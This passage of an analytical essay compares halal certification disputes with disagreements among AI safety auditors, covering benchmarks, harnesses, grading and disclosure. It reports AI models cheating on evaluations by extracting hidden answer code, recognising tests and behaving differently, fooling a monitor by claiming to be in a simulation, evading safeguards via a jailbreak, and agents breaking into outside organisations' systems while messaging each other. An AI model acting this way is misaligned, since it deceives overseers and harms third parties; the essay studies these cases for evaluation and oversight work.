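In April 2025 BPJPH and the food and drug agency announced that laboratory tests had found traces of pork in nine products, mostly marshmallows and jellies. Seven had halal certificates. FoodNavigator-Asia's *Indonesia halal authority issues warnings after multiple food products found to contain* (2025) reports that six of the nine came from China, two from the Philippines and one from Indonesia. BPJPH withdrew them from sale and imposed sanctions. The seven certificates dated from 2021 to 2024, according to a commentary from the Asia Pacific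 Solidarity Network (2025), so some products may have been on sale with pork in them for years.

LPPOM, the inspection body that had audited all seven products, defended its work. Its original laboratory tests had found no pork. The batches BPJPH had tested were no longer on sale, so LPPOM tested others. It had results for four of the seven products, from two laboratories and several methods, and none contained detectable pork.

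This was a disagreement over findings, but both sets of tests could be correct. If one batch in 20 contained pork, perhaps because a supplier had sent the wrong gelatin, a test of one random batch would miss it 95% of the time. Contamination or a laboratory error could also explain the difference. LPPOM had its reputation to protect, but it published batch numbers and methods that others could check.

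The error also affected Malaysia, where JAKIM recalled the products and asked importers to help remove them from the market, the national news agency Bernama reported. Countries that rely on each other's checks can repeat each other's mistakes, although in this case both countries corrected the error.

Strausz's argument that a monopoly certifier stays honest because it has more to lose does not apply well to a state certifier. Indonesian food companies have to go back to BPJPH whatever buyers think of it, because the law requires certification, so the pressure to inspect carefully must come from voters, ministers, courts or other agencies. In the sweets case, it came from spot checks in shops, which BPJPH ran with an agency that doesn't issue halal certificates.

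### Indonesia's moving deadline

Indonesia is also trying to certify far more products. Certification became mandatory for part of the food trade in October 2024, and the government offered small businesses a million free certificates in 2025, with help from about 115,000 assistants. Inspectors have struggled to keep up. Yuliastuti (2026), in *INDEF*, reported a shortage of auditors, inspection bodies concentrated on Java, problems with the online application system, and technical rules that kept changing.

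The next stage was due on 18 October 2026. On 10 October BPJPH ruled out any postponement, according to Antara News' *Indonesia rules out delay in mandatory halal certification policy* (2026). A week later, one day before the deadline, the government postponed much of it. Antara News' *RI extends halal certification mandate for select sectors to Oct. 2028* (2026) gives the new dates:

| Products and businesses | New deadline or start date |
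|---|---|
| Food and drink from micro and small businesses | 17 October 2028 |
| Imported food, drink and slaughtered products | 18 October 2028 |
| Food and drink services, except slaughtering | 18 October 2028 |
| Cosmetics, health supplements, natural medicines and some consumer goods | 17 October 2028 |

The deadlines for ordinary medicines stayed the same, at 2029 for those sold without a prescription and 2034 for most others.

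The government said that businesses and certifiers needed more time, and that it had set the date for imports with unfinished mutual recognition agreements in mind. CNN Indonesia's *MUI Tak Setuju Wajib Halal Ditunda, Ini Alasannya* (2026) reported that the Ulema Council opposed the delay. Foreign exporters also had reason to be annoyed, because in August DAFF's *Indonesia* (2026), a notice from Australia's agriculture department, had told them to expect the new rules on 18 October.

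The Asia Pacific Solidarity Network's commentary argues that only non-halal products should need a label, because mandatory certification is costly and creates opportunities for corruption. In a mostly Muslim country, this would mean far fewer labels and audits. But a manufacturer that didn't know its gelatin contained pork would have no reason to add the label, so someone would still have to test products such as marshmallows.

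## How AI safety auditors can reach different results on the same system

Suppose two AI safety auditors assess the same model, and one passes it while the other fails it. Any of the reasons halal certifiers disagree could explain this. The auditors may have different rules about how much help with a cyberattack is too much. Their scope may differ, with only one testing for cyberattacks at all. One may be more rigorous and give the model better tools and more time. Or one may make an error, such as using software that marks correct answers wrong.

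Disagreements over rules and disagreements over findings are harder to tell apart in AI audits than in halal inspections. A lamb was either alive or dead when the slaughterman cut its throat, even if nobody checked. Whether a model can break into a company's network depends on the tools it has, the time it has and the number of attempts it gets. Two careful auditors can give the same model different tools, get different results and both report them accurately.

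### An auditor against a developer

One well-documented disagreement is between an auditor and a developer rather than two auditors. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, argued in a February 2026 risk report that Claude Opus 4.6 and the company's less capable models posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR (2026) reviewed that part of the report with access to some unpublished material and concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its claim.

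Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how people used the model. METR thought the sample was too small and the questions too coarse, and its own earlier research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a no. METR's broader objection was that Anthropic had overlooked how AI could greatly speed up AI research before fully automating it.

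Yet METR agreed that the risk was very low. By the time of the review, there was more evidence, including METR's own tests, that the model could not do research on its own in key fields. METR would probably have disagreed on Anthropic's evidence alone. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) is an updated version that allows for changes Anthropic planned to make, and it still finds the support inadequate.

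METR reached a similar but milder verdict in March 2026, when it reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6. METR (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe was "very low but not negligible", but considered several of the supporting claims weak. It was more confident in the risk estimate because the public had already used the model for weeks without a major incident.

A pass-or-fail label could not convey the findings of either review. Two auditors could agree with METR on every point and still issue opposite labels if one certifies that a developer's conclusion is true and the other requires the developer to have proved it. They would be disagreeing over rules, much as the HMC does when it refuses to certify stunned meat that its chairman accepts may be halal.

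### Choosing what to test

An auditor must first choose which risk to test, and outside testers of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 chose different ones. OpenAI's guidance, *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (29 May 2026), describes two of the tests. Experts at the UK AI Security Institute found a single attack method that got past the model's safeguards across a set of malicious hacking requests. Apollo Research tested whether the model would deliberately do badly if a high score might stop its release, and the model still answered correctly.

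Read alone, the British result would make someone worry about GPT-5.5, and Apollo's would probably reassure them. The results don't contradict each other, because they concern different risks. Auditors also have no agreed way to choose among risks. In 2025 an international network of government AI institutes discussed whether evaluators should begin with a theory of how the thing they measure could cause harm. According to UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, the network left the question open.

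Auditors who choose the same risk still need to choose tasks to test it with. Many use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks for comparing models. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports on an exercise by nine members of the network. It included tests of two models on two hacking benchmarks, and testers also varied the prompts, tools and other settings. The choice of benchmark affected the results more than anything else.

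Both models did much worse on Cybench, a set of 40 professional-level tasks, than on Intercode, a set of 79 tasks. An auditor who used only Intercode would therefore have rated both models' hacking ability much higher than an auditor who used only Cybench would have. Each benchmark is a reasonable test of hacking, so neither auditor would have made a mistake.

The choice of benchmarks also seems to explain most of a disagreement about DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model. The developer's figures put it level with American models released about two months earlier. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) put it about eight months behind. CAISI (2026) compared it with several American models, including Claude Opus 4.6:

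| Benchmark | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| OTIS-AIME-2025 (mathematics) | 97% | 92% |
| GPQA-Diamond (science questions) | 90% | 91% |
| ARC-AGI-2, semi-private set (abstract puzzles) | 46% | 63% |
| PortBench (rewriting software in another language) | 44% | 60% |

The two models do about equally well on the public mathematics and science benchmarks, but DeepSeek's model does much worse on the two benchmarks whose tasks are not public. CAISI also reproduced DeepSeek's result on GPQA-Diamond, so the dispute is mostly about which tests should count. DeepSeek had a commercial reason to choose flattering tests, and CAISI belongs to the government of a rival country. But CAISI committed to its list of benchmarks in advance, so it could not pick them after seeing the scores.

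Two outside testers also disagree about whether America's lead over China in AI is growing. According to The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race*, CAISI's figures show the lead growing, while those of Artificial Analysis, a private testing firm, show it roughly constant. Both measure the models' capabilities, not their safety.

### Harness and budget

A harness is the set of tools, prompts, memory and computing budget that an evaluator gives a model during a test. One harness might let the model run programs, keep notes and retry failed steps, while a simpler one only passes commands back and forth. OpenAI warns that a model may finish a long task in the better harness but never in the simpler one.

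OpenAI's example is GPT-5.5 on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks. A long attack soon fills the model's working memory, which can hold only a limited amount of text. GPT-5.5 did better when the harness condensed the earlier steps and kept the useful information. An auditor whose harness didn't do this would have underestimated the danger.

Epoch AI, a research group, reports that changing only the harness on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 software problems, made a difference of up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for the Chinese model Kimi K2 Thinking. It also found that many evaluators write their own prompts and settings even for simple multiple-choice tests, although these choices usually matter much less.

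The computing budget can matter even more. Evaluators usually set it in tokens, the words and pieces of words that a model reads and writes. OpenAI cites a test by the UK AI Security Institute in which raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance on cyber ranges by up to 59%. Performance was still rising at the highest budget, so that result was only a lower limit on what the model could do.

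More computing does not always raise a system's score. In the hacking exercise described by Seah and colleagues, models solved almost no additional tasks when the budget doubled from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens. One model ran out of tokens on about 81% of the Cybench tasks it failed, but it used the extra tokens on approaches that did not work. An auditor needs to try several budgets to find out whether the score has levelled off, and the extra testing costs money.

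The number of attempts a model gets also changes its score. *AI companies’ eval reports mostly don’t support their claims* describes how Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on a test of AI research, then recalculated it to allow for several attempts and got about 0.72. A gap this large is possible because a model with a 15% chance of solving a task on each attempt has a 73% chance (1 − 0.85⁸) of solving it at least once in eight, if the attempts are independent.

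Two auditors who run the same test in the same way can still get different results by chance. When testers gave each of two models ten attempts at each of the 79 Intercode tasks, one model solved 39 tasks on some attempts but not others, and the other model did so on 45. Two auditors who allowed only one attempt per task could therefore get different results on many of them.

A larger budget, like more visits by a halal inspector, gives an AI auditor a better chance of finding a problem. But halal inspection reaches a limit once the inspector watches every slaughter, and an AI auditor can nearly always spend more, so two thorough AI auditors could stop at very different points.

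Auditors may also run the test for different purposes. An auditor who compares models needs to give them all the same harness, because otherwise a model may score higher only because it had better tools. An auditor who wants to find the worst that one model could do should build the strongest harness it can. OpenAI and Epoch AI both accept that these are separate purposes.

OpenAI asks auditors who test its models' capabilities to do at least one run with Codex, its own coding tool. OpenAI benefits if Codex becomes the normal way to test models, but the request is also reasonable because many users will have the same tool. A more capable tool can also make a model look more dangerous, which a developer might prefer to avoid.

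### The version under test

Auditors can test different versions of a model without realising it. A developer may keep training a model after an auditor has seen it, or change the safeguards around it. If anyone can download the model, results can also depend on which company hosts it. Epoch AI ran the same models through several hosts and got different scores, partly because some hosts returned errors, cut answers short or allowed fewer tokens than they advertised. One host never received the setting for how much reasoning the model should do, so the model scored equally well at all three levels.

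A larger difference can arise when only one auditor has access to a version without safeguards. Suppose a model can solve 60 of 100 hacking tasks, but its safeguards make it refuse 45 of those 60. An auditor testing the ordinary product would report 15%, and one testing the unprotected version would report 60%. The lower figure measures what the model would do for a user who doesn't get past the safeguards, while the higher one measures what it could do for someone who broke them or stole the model.

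OpenAI gave METR both an unprotected version and the final version of GPT-5.6 Sol. In a statement on hacking tests, OpenAI (2026) explains that some testers work with lowered safeguards to measure a model's underlying capabilities. Their results do not describe the model's ordinary behaviour, and a reader who missed this could easily think they contradicted a test of the public product.

### Grading

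METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol is probably the clearest example of how much grading can matter. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of the software tasks that the model would complete half the time. It measures length by how long a person would take. The model often cheated, for example by extracting hidden code that contained the expected answer. METR (2026) calculated the time horizon in three ways:

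| How METR counted the cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its usual practice | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all, leaving those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range METR can measure reliably |

The longest estimate is more than 20 times the shortest, although the model, the tasks and the answers are the same. METR trusts none of the three. Each method is defensible, because a model that finds a forbidden shortcut has not shown that it can do the task, but it has shown some skill at finding shortcuts. An auditor also has to notice the cheating. Before human reviewers examined an earlier test of GPT-5.4, the model's time horizon appeared to be about 13 hours. According to OpenAI, the estimate fell to about six hours once METR stopped counting successes that came from exploiting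 flaws in the test.

Many evaluators now use AI models as graders because people are slow and expensive. In the international exercise, two AI graders and human graders judged whether AI agents (models that carry out tasks with tools) had acted safely when faced with fraud or private information. UK AISI's official summary, *International joint testing exercise*, reports that one AI grader disagreed with the humans in about 23% of cases and the other in about 28%. The AI graders were usually more lenient.

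Some of these disagreements were over rules. When an agent began a malicious task and then stopped to ask the user a question, the human graders failed it for starting, while some AI graders passed it because it had not finished. The human graders also disagreed with each other about whether an agent may send a patient's details to a doctor without removing the name, and some were more willing than others to mark a case as impossible to judge.

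### The threshold for concern

Auditors who agree on a measurement can still reach opposite verdicts. Suppose a model fails a standard if its time horizon is 20 hours or more. Under METR's usual practice, the best estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol is 11.3 hours, with a confidence interval that extends to 40 hours. An auditor who goes by the best estimate would pass the model, but one who wants to be confident that the true figure is below 20 hours would fail it.

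METR judged, without using a cut-off of this kind, that the model did not reach the "Critical" level for self-improvement in OpenAI's safety framework. Because it had decided that its own measurement was unreliable, it relied mainly on other scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI. An auditor who did not have those scores, or trusted them less because they came from the developer, could reasonably have refused to give a verdict.

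Halal certifiers at least publish rules that shoppers can compare, whereas AI auditors have few shared standards. The international network, now abbreviated NAAIMES, finished its first guidance for outside evaluators in July 2026. Its *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) covers how to choose a benchmark, run it and check for faults. It leaves out tests of agents, tests of safeguards and the interpretation of results, where auditors often have the most room to differ. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) names agents as a priority for the network's next guidance.

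### Three institutes, one model

The network's first joint test is a rare case of several institutes deliberately testing the same model at the same time. In October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Llama 3.1 405B, a model from Meta that anyone could download. Their report, International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*, gives their scores on two easy public benchmarks:

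| Institute | School mathematics problems (GSM8K), first result | GSM8K after correction | Reading comprehension (SQuAD2.0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 89.9% | 96.2% | 77.5 |
| United Kingdom | 94.8% | 94.8% | 73.3 |
| United States | 96.4% | 96.4% | 82.7 |

All three institutes had shown the model eight worked examples before the mathematics problems, so they expected similar results. When they compared their code and records, they found differences in how their software picked out the final answer and how much text the model could write. Singapore's original score implied that the model got about 10% of the problems wrong, and this fell to about 4% after the correction.

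The gap in reading comprehension had a different cause. The American team asked the model to reason step by step and spent extra time improving the instructions, while the other two teams gave it basic instructions. Neither approach was a mistake, so the institutes discussed how much effort a tester should put into getting a high score. They found it useful to report a range of results from different approaches.

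These were simple tests of a model that each institute could run freely, and the teams met every week. Private auditors who compete for clients might be less willing to show each other their code. If the institutes had not compared code, outsiders would have had trouble telling the mistake in the mathematics test from the deliberate choice in the reading test.

More complicated tests leave more room for error. In the later hacking exercise, the models ran into faults in their simulated computers on 13% to 40% of the tasks they failed. The tasks were still solvable, but the faults may have lowered the scores. Write-ups can also contain mistakes. Seah and colleagues report that making the output more random reduced Model E's success but not Model F's, while the official summary swaps the two models.

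### Rival ratings of AI companies

Several organisations rate AI companies instead of individual models. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2025* put Anthropic first with a C+, OpenAI second and Google DeepMind third. The institute is a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of AI. SaferAI, a French non-profit, also published ratings in 2025, giving Anthropic 35%, OpenAI 33%, Meta 22%, Google DeepMind 20% and xAI 18%.

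SaferAI and the Future of Life Institute both put Anthropic and OpenAI at the top, but they disagree about third place. SaferAI scored Meta and Google DeepMind only two percentage points apart, so a small change in its scoring could have reversed their order. They may also disagree partly because SaferAI rated how companies identify and manage risks, while the Future of Life Institute also considered areas such as privacy, governance and whistleblowing policies.

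A company's rank can also change quickly between editions of the same rating. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) moved Meta up from sixth to fourth and xAI down from fourth to seventh. Anthropic stayed first with a score of 2.66, where an A is worth 4, according to eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026). eWeek also says the scores do not certify how safely any particular model works. A buyer could not use either rating to decide whether to deploy Claude or Gemini in a hospital.

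### Dividing up a disagreement

Researchers have studied conflicting ratings much more thoroughly in finance. Investors who care about a company's effect on workers or the environment can buy environmental, social and governance (ESG) ratings. *Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, 2022) compared six such ratings for the same 924 companies. The correlation between two raters averaged 0.54, where 1 would mean perfect agreement. Credit ratings from different agencies have a correlation of 0.99.

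Berg and colleagues divide the disagreement into three parts. Scope divergence arises when one rater includes something that another leaves out, such as lobbying. Measurement divergence arises when raters assess the same thing differently. One might judge how a company treats its workers by staff turnover, and another by lawsuits. Weight divergence arises when raters give the same thing different importance in the total score.

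Suppose two AI auditors score the same model out of 10, with higher scores for safer models:

| Risk | Auditor A's score | Auditor A's weight | Auditor B's score | Auditor B's weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | 8 | 50% | 5 | 60% |
| Deception | 6 | 50% | 6 | 20% |
| Theft of the model | Not tested | None | 2 | 20% |
| Overall | 7.0 | | 4.6 | |

The overall scores differ by 2.4 points. If B ignored theft and kept the relative weights of the other two risks, its score would rise from 4.6 to 5.25, so scope accounts for 0.65 points. If B then weighted cyberattacks and deception equally, as A does, its score would rise to 5.5, so weight accounts for another 0.25. The remaining 1.5 points come from measurement, because the auditors judged the risk of cyberattacks differently. Doing these steps in a different order could change the shares slightly.

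Berg and colleagues used a more careful version of this method. They sorted 709 indicators into 64 categories and estimated the weight each rater gave each category. Measurement accounted for 56% of the disagreement between raters, scope for 38% and weight for 6%. Publishing a common set of weights would therefore have done little to reduce the disagreement.

They also found a rater effect that explained 15% of the variation in category scores. A company that did well with a rater in one category tended to do well with the same rater in others. If AI auditors behave similarly, one that admires a developer might be slightly generous in every test, and having the same auditor run more tests would not remove the bias.

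Investors pay for ESG ratings, so companies cannot get a favourable one by choosing which rater to pay. The raters still disagree widely. Stopping AI developers from shopping for a lenient auditor would remove one reason for auditors to be lenient, but it probably would not make honest auditors agree.

### Which part is largest in AI

When two bodies test an AI system for the same risk, measurement also seems to be the largest source of disagreement. It includes harnesses, budgets, grading and the choice between Cybench and Intercode, since both measure hacking. Scope probably matters more when someone compares whole reports, because outside testers often examine different risks. Weights matter little unless an auditor combines its results into a single score. The threshold for concern has no equivalent in the ESG study, because ESG raters score companies instead of passing or failing them.

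The division between scope and measurement depends partly on definitions. Berg and colleagues point out that if they had matched only identical indicators, the raters would have had no indicators in common, and all the disagreement would have counted as scope. Similarly, if someone treats hacking with a simple harness and hacking with a powerful one as separate abilities, auditors who use different harnesses differ in scope rather than measurement.

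Nobody seems to have calculated these shares for AI audits. Most of the figures on harnesses, budgets and grading come from evaluators who varied their own settings. These figures show how far apart two auditors' results could be, but competent auditors might often choose similar settings. The joint test of Llama involved three institutes, but it was meant to improve their methods, not to decide whether the model was safe.

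Nobody seems to have published two formal audits of the same AI system against the same standard, either. Even a single outside review is far from routine. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covers AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, was a pilot. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) noted in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, could have requested an outside review of the company's August 2026 risk report but had not. Berg and colleagues had six ratings for each of 924 companies, but anyone repeating their study with AI audits would struggle to find two for one model.

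## What can be observed, and where the comparison fails

One might think AI audits differ from halal certification because buyers cannot see what the auditor saw. But halal shoppers can't see it either, and they have relied on certifiers for decades. If observation is what separates the two markets, the difference must lie in what other people can observe on the buyer's behalf. Five questions help to locate it:

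| Question | Halal meat | AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| Can a buyer read the rule? | Usually, and the main rules are short | Partly, but companies withhold some of the evidence |
| Can an outsider watch the process? | Yes, if the certifier pays for an inspector | Only with the developer's permission, and mostly through records |
| Is there a cheap physical test? | For pork, but not for the manner of slaughter | No, and tests of ability can show its presence but not its absence |
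| Does the product stay the same after inspection? | The slaughter does, although later handling can spoil the meat | Often not |
| Do failures come to light? | Sometimes, after years | Sometimes, after days or months |

Much of the evidence comes from two scandals. Midamar, an Iowa company, falsely sold $4.9 million worth of beef as halal, according to Hopkins and colleagues, and the certifier that vouched for the beef had the same owners. In July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' computers during hacking tests. OpenAI (2026) reported that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes break-ins by Claude models at three unnamed organisations.

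### Reading the rule

A halal rule can be as short as "no stunning", so a buyer who hears that two certifiers disagree about a lamb can often look up the reason in a few minutes. When a certifier publishes its rules, others can also catch it breaking them. Midamar and its certifier, Islamic Services of America (ISA), claimed on their websites that firing a bolt into an animal's brain negates halal slaughter. The U.S. Attorney's Office's *Midamar and ISA Owners Plead Guilty* records that ISA certified meat from cattle stunned this way.

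AI companies black out parts of the safety policies and risk reports they publish. METR (2026) received the full version of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 and also reviewed the cuts Anthropic made for the public version. Other readers must rely on METR's opinion of the missing passages. Brundage and colleagues complain that public information rarely gives the exact conditions of a test or shows whether a company softened or withheld bad results. They still favour shortened reports for the public, with full ones for company boards and some regulators, because the details can include trade secrets and security weaknesses.

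That is a sensible compromise, but it makes conflicting verdicts more harmful than in the halal trade. If one auditor passes a model and another fails it, readers may not be able to tell whether the auditors applied different rules or found different facts.

### Watching the process

A halal inspector can stand beside the slaughter line and watch every cut. The act is short and happens in one place, and a trained person can see or hear most of what the rule requires. But an official can be in the building without checking what a halal buyer cares about. According to an Associated Press report on Halal Focus, when prosecutors charged Midamar's founder, Bill Aossey, his lawyer argued that government meat inspectors had been present and had not objected. A jury still convicted Aossey.

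Outsiders don't normally watch an AI developer train a model, but computers record what the model does during a test, including the reasoning it writes out as it works. These records can be searched later, whereas a halal certifier that doubts an inspector's work can hardly re-examine millions of past slaughters. Anthropic first searched 141,006 test runs for signs that Claude had reached the internet. In September 2026 it described a wider search of about 481 million transcripts, in which a first scan picked out 9.2 million for Claude to review.

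Nobody could read so many transcripts without AI, and AI reviewers can be fooled. When Anthropic tested new monitoring software on the records of the incidents, it found that the software would have missed the one involving Claude Mythos 5, because it accepted the model's written claim to be in a simulation. A halal inspector would make a similar mistake if he recorded that the prayer had been said because the slaughterman's notes mentioned it.

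Even people with the full record can change their minds about it. In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models' values. The models had been told in their instructions that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had given them access, and they had apparently mistaken real companies for part of the exercise. By September, after studying the transcripts more closely, Anthropic had decided that the models had been reckless and had explained away evidence that the targets were real. It admitted that it had relied too much on what Claude wrote about its own beliefs.

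If one company can reach two verdicts on the same transcripts within two months, two auditors can too. A disagreement between auditors would do more harm than one between halal inspectors, because outsiders usually cannot see the records. Anthropic released the Mythos 5 transcript, and it has signed an agreement that gives METR wide access to the others and lets employees share confidential information. But the agreement initially runs for eight weeks, and both sides must agree to extend it.

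### Testing for pork, and for danger

DNA tests for pork are getting easier to use. Yusop, Abu Bakar and colleagues developed a strip test that works without the machine the standard method needs (*Rapid Detection of Porcine DNA in Meatball Using Recombinase Polymerase Amplification*, 2022). Outsiders can therefore check certifiers' work on a large scale, at least for pork.

Nusupbaeva, Kobzhassarov and colleagues (2026), in *Molecular Detection of Undeclared Porcine DNA in Processed Meat Products*, tested 195 products from shops in Kazakhstan, none of them labelled as pork. They found pork DNA in 19 of the 65 halal-certified products and 38 of the 130 others, which is 29.2% of each group. In 18 of the 19 certified products the concentration was high, which suggests that pork was an ingredient rather than a trace from shared equipment. With samples this small, the true rates could differ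 by about ten percentage points, but certification clearly was not keeping pork out. Kazakhstan has several certifiers with no common audit rules, and some of the labels may have been counterfeit.

Other surveys give very different results. In *Complementary Molecular and Spectroscopic Approaches for Meat Authentication*, Myrzakozha, Karlova and colleagues (2026) report pork DNA in 64 of 85 products labelled halal and cite a Thai survey that found none in 1,811. They warn against judging a whole market by one set of samples. Their test could not show how much pork a product contained or how it got there.

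DNA tests can identify the species but can't show how the animal was slaughtered. Myrzakozha and colleagues used infrared light to distinguish muscle from bled and unbled mice. But ordinary slaughterhouses drain the blood too, so even a perfect test for blood would not identify halal meat. *Detection of Pork in Beef Meatballs Using LC-HRMS Based Untargeted Metabolomics* cites more promising research that found chemical differences between halal-slaughtered chickens and others. Such a method might one day show how a bird was killed, but it could not show whether anyone said the prayer.

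AI evaluations have a different weakness. In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue that a test can prove that a model has an ability but not that it lacks one. In one test, GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of a set of software flaws. When other researchers gave the same model better tools, it exploited 71% on the first attempt and all of them when allowed several attempts. The first result was accurate, but it was far below the limit of the model's ability.

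A negative DNA test doesn't prove absence either. Cooking at high temperatures can destroy the DNA, as *Adulteration detection technologies used for halal/kosher food products* notes, and the next packet may differ from the one tested. But the pork test has a known detection limit. The manufacturer of the kit that Myrzakozha and colleagues cite as a benchmark says it can detect pork at 0.01% of a raw meat mixture by weight. An AI auditor cannot give such a figure for a negative result, because nobody knows how much better the model would do with tools that don't exist yet.

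Barnett and Thiergart accept that tests could in principle be good enough for one purpose, judging whether criminals could misuse a model. The testers would only need to be better than the criminals at getting dangerous work out of it. The testers might manage this if they had a version without safety training and the criminals did not, but a well-funded government could still outdo the testers.

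Some conflicts between AI auditors are therefore easier to resolve than conflicts between halal certifiers. If one auditor gets a model to break into a test network and another does not, the model can do it, unless the first auditor made a mistake. A buyer who sees both results should rely on the first. If the developer publishes only the second, the conflict does more harm than a halal one, because the result that shows what the model can do is hidden.

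### Models that recognise a test

Inspectors make unannounced visits partly because a slaughterman could say the prayer only when they are around. Tests of the meat itself don't have this problem, but Barnett and Thiergart warn that an AI model may recognise a test and then hide an ability or behave better than it would elsewhere.

Anthropic ran into this problem when it built a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, misbehaved in about 30%, but only after writing that their surroundings were simulated. They were right, so Anthropic cannot be sure how they would act on the real internet. In the original incident, Mythos 5 had described the real internet as a simulation.

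When METR (2026) reviewed the sabotage report on Opus 4.6 in March 2026, it disagreed most with Anthropic about how well the company's alignment assessment would detect a model with bad tendencies. An early version of Opus 4.6 had already broken into outside systems in January, but Anthropic did not discover this until August. The company now accepts that its checks before release gave no warning of misbehaviour this serious.

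Inconsistent verdicts are more harmful in AI auditing than in halal certification because a model may recognise that it is being tested. An auditor whose test looks artificial could pass a model that fails a more realistic one, and readers would have little way of knowing which test the model had recognised. A halal certifier that suspects a slaughterman of following the rules only when watched can keep an inspector there all day.

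### Changes after the inspection

A correct verdict on how a chicken was slaughtered stays correct, because nothing that happens later can change how it died. Someone can still mislabel the meat or let it touch pork, and the next batch may be slaughtered differently.

Developers keep changing their AI systems, so a verdict can become misleading within days or weeks, as Brundage and colleagues point out. They recommend that auditors state the assumptions behind each finding and withdraw it automatically when those assumptions no longer hold. By the time Anthropic found the January incident, it considered Opus 4.6 an older model, so the news was less useful to customers than it would have been in February.

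AI models change often, so two auditors can reach different verdicts just by testing a few weeks apart. This makes conflicting verdicts more confusing than in halal certification. Auditors could easily remove some of the confusion by including the date and exact model version with each verdict.

### How failures come to light

Midamar's fraud went on for about three years before the authorities heard of it. The U.S. Attorney's Office's *Former Midamar Operations Manager Sentenced* reports that between 2007 and 2009 employees replaced the official inspection marks on packets of meat with those of a different plant, so that the beef could enter countries that would have refused it. In early 2010 the US Department of Agriculture learned that mislabelled Midamar meat had turned up in a warehouse in Indonesia, and it then found at least 22 such shipments to Indonesia and Malaysia.

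Midamar also filled some halal orders with kosher beef that rabbis had slaughtered without any Muslim taking part. Unlike the false marks, this left no evidence on the packets, and investigators learned of it from Philip Payne, the former operations manager. ISA was one of the few American certifiers that Malaysia, Indonesia and three Gulf states had approved, according to Associated Press' *US companies plead guilty to conspiracy over halal exports*, so official recognition had not prevented the fraud.

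The OpenAI incident came out much faster. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives the dates:

- In late May an OpenAI team noticed agents leaving each other messages and reaching the internet without permission. Managers who dealt with a related security problem in early July did not realise that the agents had a message board.
- On 10 July the agents began using other people's Hugging Face credentials, and over the next two days they got deep into its systems.
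- On 16 July Hugging Face, which had detected the intrusion itself, announced it publicly.
- On 19 July an OpenAI security alert led to an investigation, which connected the agents to Hugging Face the next day. OpenAI announced this on 21 July.

Anthropic began its own search on 23 July because of OpenAI's announcement. Within two days it found three incidents, the earliest from April. The two affected organisations it could reach had not noticed them. Its first search missed an incident from January, which it found only while collecting transcripts for METR.

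Freedman and Hadfield (2026) argue in *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework* that the public knows about the July incidents only because the companies chose to disclose them. They want Congress to create licensed auditors, and Freedman runs an organisation that promotes the idea. Their argument fits Anthropic's case well but OpenAI's less well, because Hugging Face announced the break-in five days before OpenAI did. Without OpenAI, though, Hugging Face might never have learned whose agents were responsible.

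Outsiders have since found incidents that OpenAI had not disclosed. Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* reports that researchers documented more than 15,000 edits by OpenAI's agents to a German-language wiki. OpenAI said it had not disclosed the edits because they resembled incidents it had already shared, and conceded that it needed standards for deciding what to disclose. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say* that independent researchers then traced agents that seemed to be OpenAI's to at least a dozen other sites.

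These failures took between a few days and seven months to discover, compared with about three years for Midamar's. That is weak evidence that AI is easier to police than halal meat, because the intrusions left traces on other people's computers, while a model that quietly helped someone plan a crime might leave none outside the developer's records. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* warns that companies may have failed to catch or report much worse cases.

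Conflicting verdicts do less harm when failures are discovered quickly, because people soon learn which auditor to trust. Ordinary misbehaviour by AI agents may well be discovered faster than failures in the halal trade. But quick discovery does not help with the worst risks, because only the catastrophe itself would prove the strict auditor right.

### Where AI is easier to observe

Anyone can question a public AI model, and a customer who distrusts two conflicting audits can test the model on their own work or pay for a third audit. Halal shoppers can't have an inspector observe a slaughter that has already happened. If a model is available to download, outsiders can also rerun an auditor's test on an identical copy, as the American, British and Singaporean institutes did with Llama.

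A developer can also replay a failure and change one detail at a time. In one of the July incidents, an unreleased Claude model stopped its attack once it realised that the target was real, and Anthropic took this as a reason for cautious optimism. Anthropic later restarted the model from earlier points in the transcript. In most reruns the model kept attacking, so it had probably stopped the first time by luck.

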